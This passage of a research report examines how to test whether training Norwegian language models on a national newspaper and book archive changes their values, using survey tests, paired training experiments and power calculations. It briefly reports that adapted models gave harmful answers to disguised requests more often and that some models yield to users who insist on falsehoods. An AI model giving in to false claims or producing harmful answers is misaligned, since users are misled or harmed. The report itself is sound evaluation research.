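Take the question of whether Norway should keep the state wine monopoly, with invented figures. Suppose 60 per cent of Norwegians would keep it and 40 per cent would abolish it, while the original model chooses "keep" with a probability of 95 per cent. The averages are then 0.775 and 0.225, so

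D(P‖M) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.775) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.225) = 0.110

D(Q‖M) = 0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.775) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.225) = 0.171

distance = √((0.110 + 0.171) / 2) = 0.37

| | Keep | Abolish | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegians | 60% | 40% | | |
| Original model | 95% | 5% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Model after archive training | 75% | 25% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Model that answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.91 |

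A rising score can mean that a model has moved towards the public or that its answers have become more random. Archive training seems to have brought the model closer to Norwegian opinion, but the model that answers at random scores best of all, because the public is divided too. The score also doesn't show which answer a model gives more often. A model that chose "keep" 44 per cent of the time would also be at a distance of 0.14, although most of its answers would favour abolition. Researchers should therefore report the answer shares along with the distance.

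*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) prompted models to represent many countries and found that their answers for all the countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every scale. A model's closeness to Norway would therefore mean little by itself. It is more useful to test whether the model moved toward Norway more than toward other countries.

Base models are harder to test. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) gave base models questions from an American census survey and shuffled the order of the options. The models then chose all options about equally often, regardless of the question or the model's size. Without shuffling, their answers had mostly reflected tendencies such as choosing option A. A multiple-choice survey of a base model could therefore miss a large effect of the archive.

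Averages can also hide how opinions are correlated. In most societies, people who want a larger role for religion are also more likely to hold certain views about mothers and work. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measured how much such patterns differ between populations and found distances of 0.64 to 0.95. A model from the French company Mistral came about as close to average American answers as one Western country does to another, but its pattern of opinions was 1.62 away from the American one, and its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's are.

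Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked a model to imagine surveying several random people on a topic and to write their replies, instead of giving it multiple-choice questions. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They ran the test in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese without naming a country, so only the language hinted at one.

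Models with better language skills did not reliably agree more closely with the public. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, which preceded the ones Norway's National Library builds on, the more skilled models agreed better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, the relationship was clearly positive only in English, and it was negative in Dutch. How consistently a model answered from one prompt to the next predicted its agreement better than language skill did. If archive training merely makes a model more consistent in Norwegian, its score may therefore rise without any change in its values. The method is also weak for this purpose because a model that describes what ten Danes would say may be using its knowledge of Danish opinion, which can differ from the advice it would give a Dane.

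### How far the form of a question changes the answer

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. When the prompt did not insist on a choice, several models never picked an option, and the model that picked one most often did so for about three quarters of the propositions. Most earlier studies had used prompts that forced a choice, so they measured positions that the models would often not have taken otherwise.

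The researchers then tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model with ten rewordings of the opening question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". The rewording moved each model further on the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and the Mistral model on 14. When the models had to argue a position in free text, the majority answer changed on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for the Mistral model. All of these changes were from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text.

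That one-way pattern suggests a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements whatever their content, and later evidence supports this. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agree with statements of a trait tend to disagree with statements of its opposite (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with the other (+0.61 to +0.81). If archive training strengthened this tendency, a voting-advice test without reversed statements would show a political shift that had not happened.

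In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effects of question format with real differences between countries. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and either reversed the order of the options or asked models to answer with an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of five leading models often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. A researcher who uses only one format could mistake such a shift for a cultural change.

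Khan and colleagues also showed that leaving out a neutral option can affect which preferences a model appears to have. An earlier study had concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The model again appeared to have such preferences on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose "no preference" every time. They took this as a sign that the test design had produced the preferences. That is plausible, but post-training may also have taught the model to give a tactful answer whenever one is available, while its other writing still favors some countries. A careful test would include both scales.

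How researchers draw answers from the model also affects the result. Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, both with some randomness, as chatbots normally work, and with the most likely word chosen at every step. He measured the mean squared difference between average answers, which is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. When the Mistral model reasoned before answering, it resembled a Western country with randomness, differing from Americans by 0.022, but without randomness it differed from them by 0.188, more than Germans differ from Iranians.

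In most of these experiments, researchers ask models about values directly, but users usually give a model some other task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task matters in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which is more democratic or has the more interesting culture. The models chose either with no stated task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. This and a related experiment produced more than 1.2 million choices.

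The models' choices differed significantly between any two tasks in 37 per cent of comparisons. Trhlik and colleagues ran further checks on one model, for which the rate was also 37 per cent. Rewording the question produced a significant difference in only 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the degree of randomness did so in 5 per cent. The bare question was not a neutral baseline, since all five models favoured richer countries more with it than they did on average. But the models' choices were far from arbitrary. When they ranked 50 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money, the rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. Most of the changes were in finer judgements within a subject, where a modest effect of an archive would probably also appear.

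A test in Norwegian cannot replace one in English, because the language of the question has no simple effect on a model's answers. Durmus and colleagues found that asking in Russian did not make a model's answers most similar to Russian ones. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) named the user's country in its prompts and varied only the language. Compared with English, the user's own language made the answers of Anthropic's Claude less individualist and those of Google's Gemini more individualist.

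### What defenders of survey tests reply

Defenders of survey tests can accept most of this evidence and argue that it calls for better procedure. Nobody would judge a country's opinion by one respondent, and people aren't perfectly consistent either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that when the same people answer on two occasions, the typical agreement between their answers is 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

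Repeated sampling removes a lot of noise. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated the morality of actions from −10 to 10, alongside changing sets of other items. Ratings of the same action typically varied by about 2.5 points, but averages over many ratings were almost perfectly reliable. Libovický found that it takes about 100 samples to get a stable survey score, while most earlier studies used between one and ten.

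However, repeating a question cannot correct a biased format. If a model tends to choose the second option because of its position, more repeats will only measure that tendency more precisely. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that used GPT-4 as a judge. For the same money, fewer repeats combined with swapping the order of the options gave slightly better agreement than repeats alone, 62.5 against 60.9 per cent. Varying the wording, as Ceron and colleagues did, helps for the same reason.

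Another reply is that researchers should compare models with each other and ignore absolute scores. If a question shifts every model's score in the same direction, subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the shift. Didenko and colleagues gave their dilemmas to 20 models, changing the topic and the model's role. For 11 of the models, they also switched the language from English to Russian and varied the degree of randomness. Scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order.

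This is a good argument for comparing a model with its own earlier version, since the two share most of their quirks, but it applies only to quirks that training doesn't change. *GYROval* always presents the options in the same order, and the option that raises the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the test's makers could identify it. If archive training made a model slightly more likely to choose the second option, its score would rise without any change in its values. The stable ranking of models also comes from comparing different companies' models, which may differ far more than two versions of one model.

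The Political Compass Test has defenders too. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models leaned in the same direction on many different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results fit this, because both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass through all ten rewordings. The direction of a model's lean therefore seems much more robust than its exact position. The test is good enough to show that a chatbot leans left, but it may miss the effect of training on an archive, which would more likely move a model a short distance within the same quarter.

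### Do national models fit their users better?

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the common belief that a country's own model understands its users best. They quizzed ten models on six countries, with 100 to 227 questions for each country drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table compares five national or regional models with two American ones, GPT-4o and Meta's small model Llama3-8B.

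| Quiz | National or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% | 46% |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% | 82% |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% | 38% |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% | 47% |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61% | 95% | 62% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. The comparison is unfair to the Thai and Nordic models because both are small, and the Nordic one comes from a Swedish institute and covers several languages. But both started from Llama3-8B, so the last column shows roughly what the extra training achieved. In Norwegian, the Nordic model got about one more question wrong than Llama did. In English, it scored 83 per cent compared with Llama's 97, so a general loss of skill may have cancelled out some gain in Norwegian knowledge.

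Native speakers then rated open-ended answers from 1 to 5. For fit with Norwegian culture, GPT-4o scored 5.0, Llama3-8B 2.9 and the Nordic model 1.8. The Nordic model also scored only 1.3 for fluency, and raters are unlikely to find that an answer fits their culture if they struggle to read it. The Korean model HyperClovaX did much better in Korean, where its continuations of a novel scored 4.7 for cultural fit, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o. There were only 15 raters for six languages, so small differences are weak evidence.

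Chae and colleagues also tested whether users could get harmful answers from the models. They disguised ten harmful requests in 75 ways each. Llama3-8B gave harmful answers in 15.6 per cent of the attempts, and the Thai and Nordic models derived from it did so two to three times as often. This suggests that local adaptation can weaken a model's safety training, although the test used only one method of attack.

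These results, from models that are now about two years old, show that local origin does not guarantee knowledge, perceived fit or safety. They do not show whether the models' values had changed. Origin does not reliably predict values either. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested two Chinese models in Chinese. Qwen's answers closely matched published scores for Chinese values, but DeepSeek's answers on hierarchy resembled those of American models.

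Newer results from Norway are more encouraging. On 11 August 2026 the research laboratory Simula published tests of 21 models in Norwegian situations, with a simulated user who keeps pressing for an unsafe answer. According to Simula's *State of AI in Norway*, the National Library's Borealis models scored up to 22.8 points higher on health questions than the Google models they came from, on a scale from 0 to 100. However, the two largest Borealis models were 3.5 to 5.1 points worse at resisting a user who confidently insists on something false.

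That second result comes close to a change in disposition, because giving in to users is a stable tendency. But it probably doesn't come from the archive. Michael Riegler, who led the work, has a working theory that training on Norwegian instructions made the models both more fluent and more accommodating. If so, anyone who tested only the finished assistant would wrongly attribute an effect of post-training to the books and newspapers.

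### A set of tests for a heritage corpus

No single test covers all this, but a modest set can.

| Test | Model | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of opposing sentence endings | Base | A lean that comes from next-word training |
| Survey questions and voting-advice statements | Post-trained | A change in stated opinions, and whether it brings the model closer to the public |
| Moral dilemmas | Post-trained | A change in values outside party politics |
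| Advice, opinion pieces and essays, compared in pairs | Post-trained | A change in opinions in ordinary use |
| Everyday requests without political content, compared in pairs | Post-trained | A change in persona |
| Knowledge quiz and comprehension check | Both | Better knowledge or language that could pass for a change in values |
| Harmful requests and persistent false claims | Post-trained | Weaker safety, or a greater tendency to give in |

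For a base model, researchers can avoid multiple choice by measuring the probability it gives to two endings of the same sentence. In an invented example, the original model follows "The wine monopoly is something Norway should" with "keep" at a probability of 0.12 and "abolish" at 0.04, or odds of 3 to 1. After archive training, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02, or odds of 5 to 1. The odds have risen by a factor of 5/3, or about 1.7. Comparing the two ratios removes most of the advantage "keep" has as the more common word. Using many differently worded openings, including some where "keep" means giving up a policy, would make the result depend less on particular wording.

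Testing the assistant requires a reversed version of each opinion statement, both orders of the options, and formats with and without a neutral answer. About 100 samples per question would be in line with Libovický's advice. The original and retrained models must be tested in exactly the same way. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) warns that even two sets of GlobalOpinionQA results may not be comparable if the choice of questions or the handling of answers differs. Measuring the distance to Danish, American and Iranian answers as well as Norwegian ones would show whether the model has moved towards Norway in particular.

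All the opinion tests should run in both Norwegian and English. If only the Norwegian answers change, and they come to match the English ones, the most likely explanation is that the model understands Norwegian better. If they change in some other way, the archive may have changed what the model expresses in Norwegian. A matching change in the English answers would suggest a more general change in the model's disposition.

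Testing for a change in persona requires prompts on which opinions hardly matter, such as consoling a friend or declining an invitation. Norwegian readers could compare the two answers in random order, say which is more formal, warmer or more hesitant, and judge separately which gives better advice. Correcting grammatical errors beforehand would stop fluency from affecting their judgements, as it may have done in Chae and colleagues' ratings. Once a model's judgements agree with the readers', it can do most of the judging.

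With so many tests, some will show a difference by chance, and researchers could easily publish only those. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, as many social scientists do. For an archive, the plan could include the direction and size of the shift that researchers expect from the archive's stance scores. Röttger and colleagues add that claims should be no broader than the tests behind them. Such tests could support the claim that a model now defends the wine monopoly more often in Norwegian opinion pieces, but it is much harder to establish that the model has Norwegian values.

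## Comparing models trained with and without the archive

Suppose the National Library's model defends the state wine monopoly in 55 per cent of its opinion pieces. The archive may have had no effect on that figure, which could instead come from Google's earlier training, the web text mixed in with the newspapers, or the instructions the library used in post-training. A paired comparison can isolate the archive's effect. Researchers train two models the same way, except that only one is trained on the archive, and then give both the same test.

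It is hard to train two models alike except for the archive, because adding text always changes something else. Suppose the common corpus has 40 billion words and the archive has 10 billion. If each model goes through its text once, the archive model trains for 25 per cent longer. If both train on 50 billion words, the model without the archive has to repeat 10 billion words of the common text. Removing 10 billion words of common text from the archive model's training to make room brings back the problem of omitted text. No pair of models avoids all three problems, so a good experiment needs at least one more model to measure the effect of the problem it accepts.

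Other differences are easier to avoid. Both models need training data with the same share of each language, or one may simply understand the test better. They also need the same post-training and the same starting weights (the internal numbers that training begins with).

Two of NorwAI's models differ in several of these respects at once. The centre trained a model with 23 billion parameters from scratch in 2023. Its 2025 model of similar size started from a reasoning model by the French company Mistral and used a corpus more than three times as large. If the two gave different answers about oil drilling, nobody could tell which difference was responsible. Two smaller NorwAI models from 2024 are much closer to a matched pair. According to Gulla and colleagues, they share an architecture, a size and a vocabulary, but one was trained from scratch and the other started from existing weights.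 Testing the values of those two could show how much of an earlier developer's influence remains after Norwegian training, though it could not isolate the archive's effect.

Post-training can also introduce national content. NorwAI recruited 53 students to prepare nearly 5,000 example instructions, of which 3,611 fall under Norwegian culture. If only the archive model received this training, researchers comparing the models would attribute any effects of the students' work to the archive.

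### What the Mímir experiment compared

Norway's national library ran a paired experiment, Mímir, using library text to test whether copyrighted material improves Norwegian language models. According to Kopinor, the government commissioned it in 2023, along with proposals for paying rights holders. In December 2024, de la Rosa and colleagues published results for 17 models with 7 billion parameters each.

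| Group | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 2 | One on the base corpus, one on the extended corpus |
| Warm-started | 2 | The same two corpora, starting from a Mistral model |
| Add-ons | 9 | The base model, trained further on one selection of protected text |
| Instruction-tuned | 4 | The first four models after post-training |

The base corpus had 40.1 billion words and the extended corpus had 82.1 billion, including about 26 billion words from protected books and newspapers. The nine add-ons covered books, newspapers, fiction, non-fiction, original Norwegian books and translations, separately or in combination. The work took 270,000 hours of processor time, according to the National Library of Norway's *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025).

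On average, the extended model scored 6.73 per cent better than the base model across the tests. Adding only newspapers to the base model's training data produced almost the same gain, 6.37 per cent, whereas adding only fiction lowered scores by 1.40 per cent. The two warm-started models differed much less, presumably because both had already gained much of the tested skill from Mistral's training.

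The fiction result suggests that the newspaper gain did not come merely from longer training, since the fiction model also trained for longer. It also complicates the rights holders' argument for a book agreement. The leaders quoted by Kopinor say there is "no doubt" that books would give a Norwegian model far better foundations, but fiction, a large category of books, did not help on Mímir's tests.

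Novels might still affect a model's persona or moral judgements more than newspapers do, because they often show people deciding what they owe each other. The tests mostly measured accuracy and competence in Norwegian, so they could have missed such an effect.

### How far the Mímir gains can be credited to the archive

The extended corpus also gained foreign-language text, which kept each language's share constant. Material other than protected books and newspapers made up 15.9 billion words, or 38 per cent, of the added text.

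The models also differed in how often they repeated their training text. The extended corpus is about twice as large as the base corpus, so for the same number of training words, a model goes through the base corpus about twice as many times. A model usually learns less from each repetition than from the one before. Part of the 6.73 per cent may therefore come from adding fresh text of any kind, including ordinary web pages.

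The add-ons avoid the foreign text but have a similar difficulty, because the selections vary in size. The library's technical report gives 5.3 billion words for fiction and 12.4 billion for non-fiction. Newspapers come to 8 or 9 billion, depending on which of the report's totals one subtracts. If the add-on models all trained for equally long, those with smaller selections repeated their text more often. If they all made the same number of passes through their selections, those with larger selections trained for longer. Either way, the ranking of the selections partly reflects their size.

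Small differences may also be due to chance. Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different models, because the starting values or the order of the texts vary. Mímir's 17 models were all of different kinds, so there are no repeated runs from which to estimate this variation. The gap of 0.36 percentage points between the extended model and the newspaper add-on may well be due to it.

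For a question about heritage, the most important limit is that the base corpus already contained library text, including public-domain books and newspapers, and official reports. Mímir therefore measured what copyright-protected text adds to a corpus that includes older heritage text. Even a values test on these models would not show how a whole national archive affects a model.

### Fairness and truthfulness are not political values

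One group of Mímir's tests covered fairness and truthfulness, which are closer to dispositions than grammar or translation are. Truthfulness tests usually ask about popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model can improve on them by learning more facts. Fairness tests usually check whether a model links social groups with stereotypes, for instance by expecting a nurse to be a woman. Stereotyping is a tendency rather than a gap in knowledge, and an archive of old newspapers could plausibly strengthen it. But a model without such stereotypes can still favour either side in a dispute about taxes.

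The results show little even about stereotypes. The paper's text and its table of results contradict each other on which model in the warm-started pair did better, so it is best to treat the two as tied until someone scores them again. A combined score for fairness and truthfulness could also hide an effect, because if a model learned both more facts and more stereotypes from the archive, the two changes might cancel out.

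Mímir did not test its models' values or political lean. Anyone who still has the models could do so without training anything new. The two models trained from scratch would be the best to test first, because a foreign company's earlier training would not influence their answers.

### The first Borealis models come in pairs

The library's current models offer another possible comparison. The library released the first Borealis models in May 2026 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a "full" and an "open" version. The two versions differ much less than they would if only the full one contained the licensed newspapers, which is what the names suggest.

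Both versions start from Google's Gemma 3 models. The documentation page for the second-smallest model, NbAiLab's *borealis-1b*, shows that it starts from a Gemma model that Google had already turned into an assistant. The National Library of Norway, which runs NbAiLab, then trained it on example instructions in Norwegian. For the full version, the library added about 10,000 tasks made from newspaper articles, in which the model writes a headline or an ingress (the short introduction after the headline). The library describes these tasks as the only difference between the two sets of instructions. Neither version had further pretraining on the licensed newspapers.

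The library's additional training was also tiny compared with Google's. NbAiLab estimates that it took 3.4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, about 0.015 per cent of the 2.1 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ used in the original training of the largest Gemma 3 model. These figures make it unlikely that the full version absorbed the outlook of the Norwegian press from 10,000 headlines and introductions, although a small amount of training can still change how an assistant behaves.

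The two versions can be compared to answer a narrow question, whether practice at writing newspaper headlines changes an assistant's style or opinions. Both versions come in five sizes, which allows five comparisons. If the tasks had no effect and the direction of each shift were random, all five would shift the same way one time in 16. The library has also published the open set of instructions, so outside researchers could train the open version several more times and see how much the results vary by chance.

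Such a test would need little computing power, since Nygård-Hansen reports running the 4-billion-parameter version on an ordinary MacBook Air. But finding no difference would not be evidence about the effects of pretraining on billions of words of newspaper text.

Comparing Borealis with Gemma instead would bring in another cause. After the Norwegian instructions, the library used a method called prompt baking to make the models safer. It works as follows:

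1. The library writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model normally reads before each conversation.
2. It records the probabilities that Borealis gives to possible next words when it has read this prompt.
3. It trains a small set of additional weights until the model gives nearly the same probabilities without the prompt.
4. It adds these weights to the model at a quarter of their full strength, because this gave the best balance between safe behaviour and general usefulness.

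A system prompt can set an assistant's tone, its caution and its willingness to take sides. If Borealis sounds more reserved than Gemma, the baked-in prompt is a more direct explanation than the newspapers. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the prompt's text and ideally a version of the model from before the prompt was baked in.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the Borealis models' values or political lean. The library's evaluation covered Norwegian language and knowledge, general knowledge in English, and safety. The library found slight improvements in the full versions on some measures and expects larger ones after proper pretraining on the licensed text. Simula found that the largest Borealis models give in more easily to an insistent user than Google's models do, but a comparison with Google's models cannot isolate the effect of the newspaper tasks either.

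### Borealis 2 has the newspapers but no confirmed partner

The second generation did have that further pretraining. For a preview released on 21 August 2026, the library took a Gemma 4 assistant and trained it first on a corpus called Aurora, then on new Norwegian instructions. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview* lists every source in Aurora, so readers can work out how much heritage text the model was trained on.

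| Source | Words | Share of Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Two large web collections | 29.6 billion | 62.3% |
| Licensed newspapers | 6.4 billion | 13.5% |
| Text from PDF files | 5.9 billion | 12.4% |
| Scanned library books | 0.8 billion | 1.7% |
| Everything else, including government websites, code and mathematics | 4.8 billion | 10.1% |
| Total | 47.6 billion | 100% |

Newspapers and scanned books together make up about 15 per cent of the text, and the named sources include no broadcaster. A change from Gemma 4 to Borealis 2 could therefore come from the archive, the far larger amount of other text or the new instructions.

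These totals count some texts more than once, because the library repeated all Nynorsk text ten times to strengthen Nynorsk. This raised Nynorsk's share of the words in the licensed newspapers from 9 per cent to half. It also gave ten times as much weight to the papers that publish in Nynorsk, which are concentrated in western Norway. If those papers differ from the Oslo press on farming, local government or the EU, the repetition shifts the political balance of the corpus too.

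The uneven mixture also allows a rough test with this one model. Newspapers supply 29 per cent of Aurora's Nynorsk text, 13 per cent of its Bokmål text and less than 0.01 per cent of its English text. If the newspapers changed the model's opinions, the difference from Gemma 4 should be largest in Nynorsk, smaller in Bokmål and smallest in English. Better comprehension could produce the same pattern, because Gemma was probably weakest in Nynorsk, so the test needs the comprehension check described earlier. It would still be worth running, since an equal change in all three languages would be evidence against the newspapers as the main cause.

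It is unclear whether Borealis 2 has a counterpart trained without newspapers. Its documentation mentions no open version, but *NbAiLab/nb-gpt-gemma4-26b-a4b-instruct-aurora-2604-pre* (2026), a page by the AI model hosting company Featherless, describes a model that the library trained from the same Gemma 4 assistant on about 90 billion tokens of "aurora-2604-open" text. In the first generation, "open" meant that the licensed material was left out. If it means the same here, the library already has a model trained on most of Aurora without the newspapers.

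The token count does not show whether the corpus included the newspapers. It works out at 1.9 tokens per word with them and 2.2 without, and both are plausible for this mixture of languages. The name on the hosting company's page may also be a mistake. The library could easily clarify this, but researchers would still have to give the hosted model the same Norwegian instructions as Borealis 2 before comparing the two as assistants.

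### The missing experiment

A proper test needs three versions of the model, all starting from the same weights. All three train on the same mixture of text, which contains no licensed newspapers. The first version also trains on the newspapers. The second also trains on the same number of words of Norwegian web text, on the same subjects and from the same years. The third gets no added text.

Suppose that the arms then defend the wine monopoly in the following shares of their opinion pieces. The figures are invented.

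| Arm | Defends the monopoly |
|---|---|
| No added text | 50% |
| Matched web text | 54% |
| Newspapers | 57% |

Of the 7-point change after training on the archive, 4 points come from more training on Norwegian text of any kind, as the web arm shows, and 3 come from the newspapers in particular. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 7 to the archive. If the web arm had also reached 57 per cent, a government could have got the same effect from web pages without a licence, and the result would not support the claim that the archive carries the nation's values.

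To match the web text to the newspaper archive, researchers first label every article and web page by subject and year. For each combination, such as farm policy in 2022, they then draw as many words of web text as the newspapers contain. They also have to remove copies of the newspaper articles from the web text, or the comparison arm will contain part of the archive. Finally, they take the chosen pages out of the common mixture so that no model is trained on them twice.

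Bokmål has enough web text to match against the newspapers. Aurora's two large web collections contain 17 billion Bokmål words, compared with 3.2 billion in the licensed newspapers. In Nynorsk they contain only 539 million words before repetition, against 318 million in the newspapers, so close matches would soon run out. It would be safer to begin with Bokmål and leave Nynorsk out of the main comparison. Old newspapers, such as those from 1890, are harder still to match because there are no web pages from that time. They could be compared with books or another country's press, but that would test something slightly different.

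Matching by subject also removes one way an archive can influence a model. Newspapers may affect a model's priorities mainly through the subjects they cover, such as by mentioning local hospitals far more often than blogs do. The matched arm removes that difference, so the comparison shows only the effect of how the two kinds of text treat the same subjects. Researchers who want to measure both effects could add a fourth arm trained on an unmatched sample of Norwegian web text.

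The choice of starting model also affects the comparison. The library's documented runs begin with Gemma models that Google had already post-trained, so Google's choices about tone and neutrality shaped the models before they were trained on the Norwegian text. Starting from a base model would better isolate the effect of next-word training. Researchers should then give all arms the same instruction tuning and test them before and after it, because post-training may reduce the difference between them.

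Each arm also needs several training runs. If repeated runs of one recipe typically differ from their average by 2 percentage points, the difference between two arms with one run each would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, however many questions the models answered. Three runs per arm would reduce the margin to about 4.5 points, and five runs to about 3. The one-run margin assumes that the researchers already know the run-to-run variation, while the other two assume that they estimate it from the runs themselves.

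This experiment would take little compute by the standards of the field. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Borealis 2 has 4 billion active parameters, so a run of 90 billion tokens would take roughly 6 × 4 billion × 90 billion, or 2.2 × 10²¹ operations. Three arms with three runs each would take about 2 × 10²², less than 1 per cent of NbAiLab's estimate for the largest Gemma 3 model. A smaller model would need even less compute, though its results might not apply to larger ones.

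If the library saves a newspaper-only model and all its settings while the book agreement is delayed, it can later train the same model with books added and measure what the books change.

### How many prompts the test needs

An experiment with well-matched models can still fail because it asks too few questions. Suppose readers see an opinion piece from each of two arms, without knowing which is which, and say which one is more favourable to state ownership. If the archive has no effect, they should pick the archive model's piece about 50 per cent of the time. With 144 prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is

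1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 144) = 0.082

or about 8 percentage points either way. A result of 55 per cent would then be compatible with no effect, and also with a true figure of more than 60 per cent.

To plan a better test, researchers decide how small an effect they want to detect and how often they want to succeed. A usual choice is 80 per cent power, which means that the test would detect a real effect of that size in four out of five attempts. For telling 55 per cent from 50, the number of prompts is

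n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The first term in the brackets limits the risk of mistaking chance for an effect, and the second limits the risk of missing a real one. Because the denominator is the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

Even 780 may be too few to detect an archive's effect. In the earlier invented example of a perfectly balanced archive, the stance score fell by only 0.04, which means that support fell by 2 percentage points, from 70 to 68 per cent of the documents that took a side. The table shows how many are needed to detect an effect of each size with 80 per cent power.

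| Type of test | 5-point effect | 2-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| Readers choose between two models' answers | 780 prompts | 4,900 prompts |
| Both models take a side on the same prompts, and 10% of their answers differ | 310 prompts | 1,960 prompts |
| The same, but 20% of their answers differ | 630 prompts | 3,920 prompts |
| Each model gets different prompts | 1,560 per model | 9,800 per model |

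Giving both models the same prompts saves a lot of work, because prompts on which they agree add no noise to the comparison. It saves the most when the models rarely disagree, which may well be the case for two versions of one model.

These numbers are correct only if every prompt provides independent evidence, and twelve rewordings of one question do not. If 144 prompts cover 12 subjects with 12 wordings each, and answers on the same subject have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of prompts falls by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, to about 33. The margin of error then grows from 8 to 17 points. Sampling each prompt 100 times gives a more precise estimate of the model's answer to that prompt, but it does not make the prompts independent. Researchers should therefore spend most of their effort on covering more subjects.

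The prompts should also resemble what people will ask. At the August launch, Sigma2's chief executive, Hildegunn Vada, described a ninth-grader who would soon use a school laptop to ask a chatbot for homework help. Essay questions from Norwegian schools would be a good source, since they cover many subjects and often invite an opinion without asking the model for its own.

If the test finds no clear difference, the margin of error shows how large an effect it could have missed. With 780 independent prompts, a result of 51 per cent has a margin of about 3.5 points, so the true figure probably lies between 47.5 and 54.5 per cent. A large effect of the archive on those subjects would then be unlikely, but the 2-point shift expected from simple arithmetic would still be possible.

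## What training on state-scripted news has been shown to do

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of Chinese newspapers by training copies of one model on three kinds of Chinese text and comparing their answers about China's government. This is one of six studies in the paper that together support the argument that governments already influence chatbots by controlling the press. Nobody has published a similar three-arm comparison for a Norwegian archive.

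The paper's China studies used two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or curated, whichever outlet prints it. One holds 530,694 party and commercial newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A national library's newspaper collection contains work by many writers who disagree with each other, so these results may not apply to it.

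### How scripted news gets into training text

Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages that developers use for pretraining. They compared its 189 million Chinese pages with the two news collections, looking for shared five-word sequences. A page counted as a match if its similarity to a news article was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that in 86 per cent of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95 per cent.

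About 3.1 million pages (1.64 per cent) matched. Among pages that named political leaders or institutions, the share was 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the name. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news website, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of this text. Some matches are documents about different events that share standard official wording, rather than copies of the same article.

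OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorized. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were typical of the state-coordinated articles. The five models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

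The models had probably seen the official phrases in training, since these were harder to guess than the ordinary ones. The researchers looked up how each opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million web pages. Of the ordinary openings, 44 per cent always continued in the same way, compared with 6 per cent of the official ones. However, memorising a phrase is not evidence that a model has adopted the opinion in it.

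### The training experiment

To test for an effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. Its original training data contained very little Chinese, so it probably included almost no state-coordinated news. The table lists the three kinds of training text and summarises each model's answer when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy.

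| Training text | How the researchers matched it | Answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | Yes, power lies with the central government |
| Scripted news | | No, China is a democracy |
| Unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers | To the scripted articles by topic, year and length | No, China has a hybrid system |
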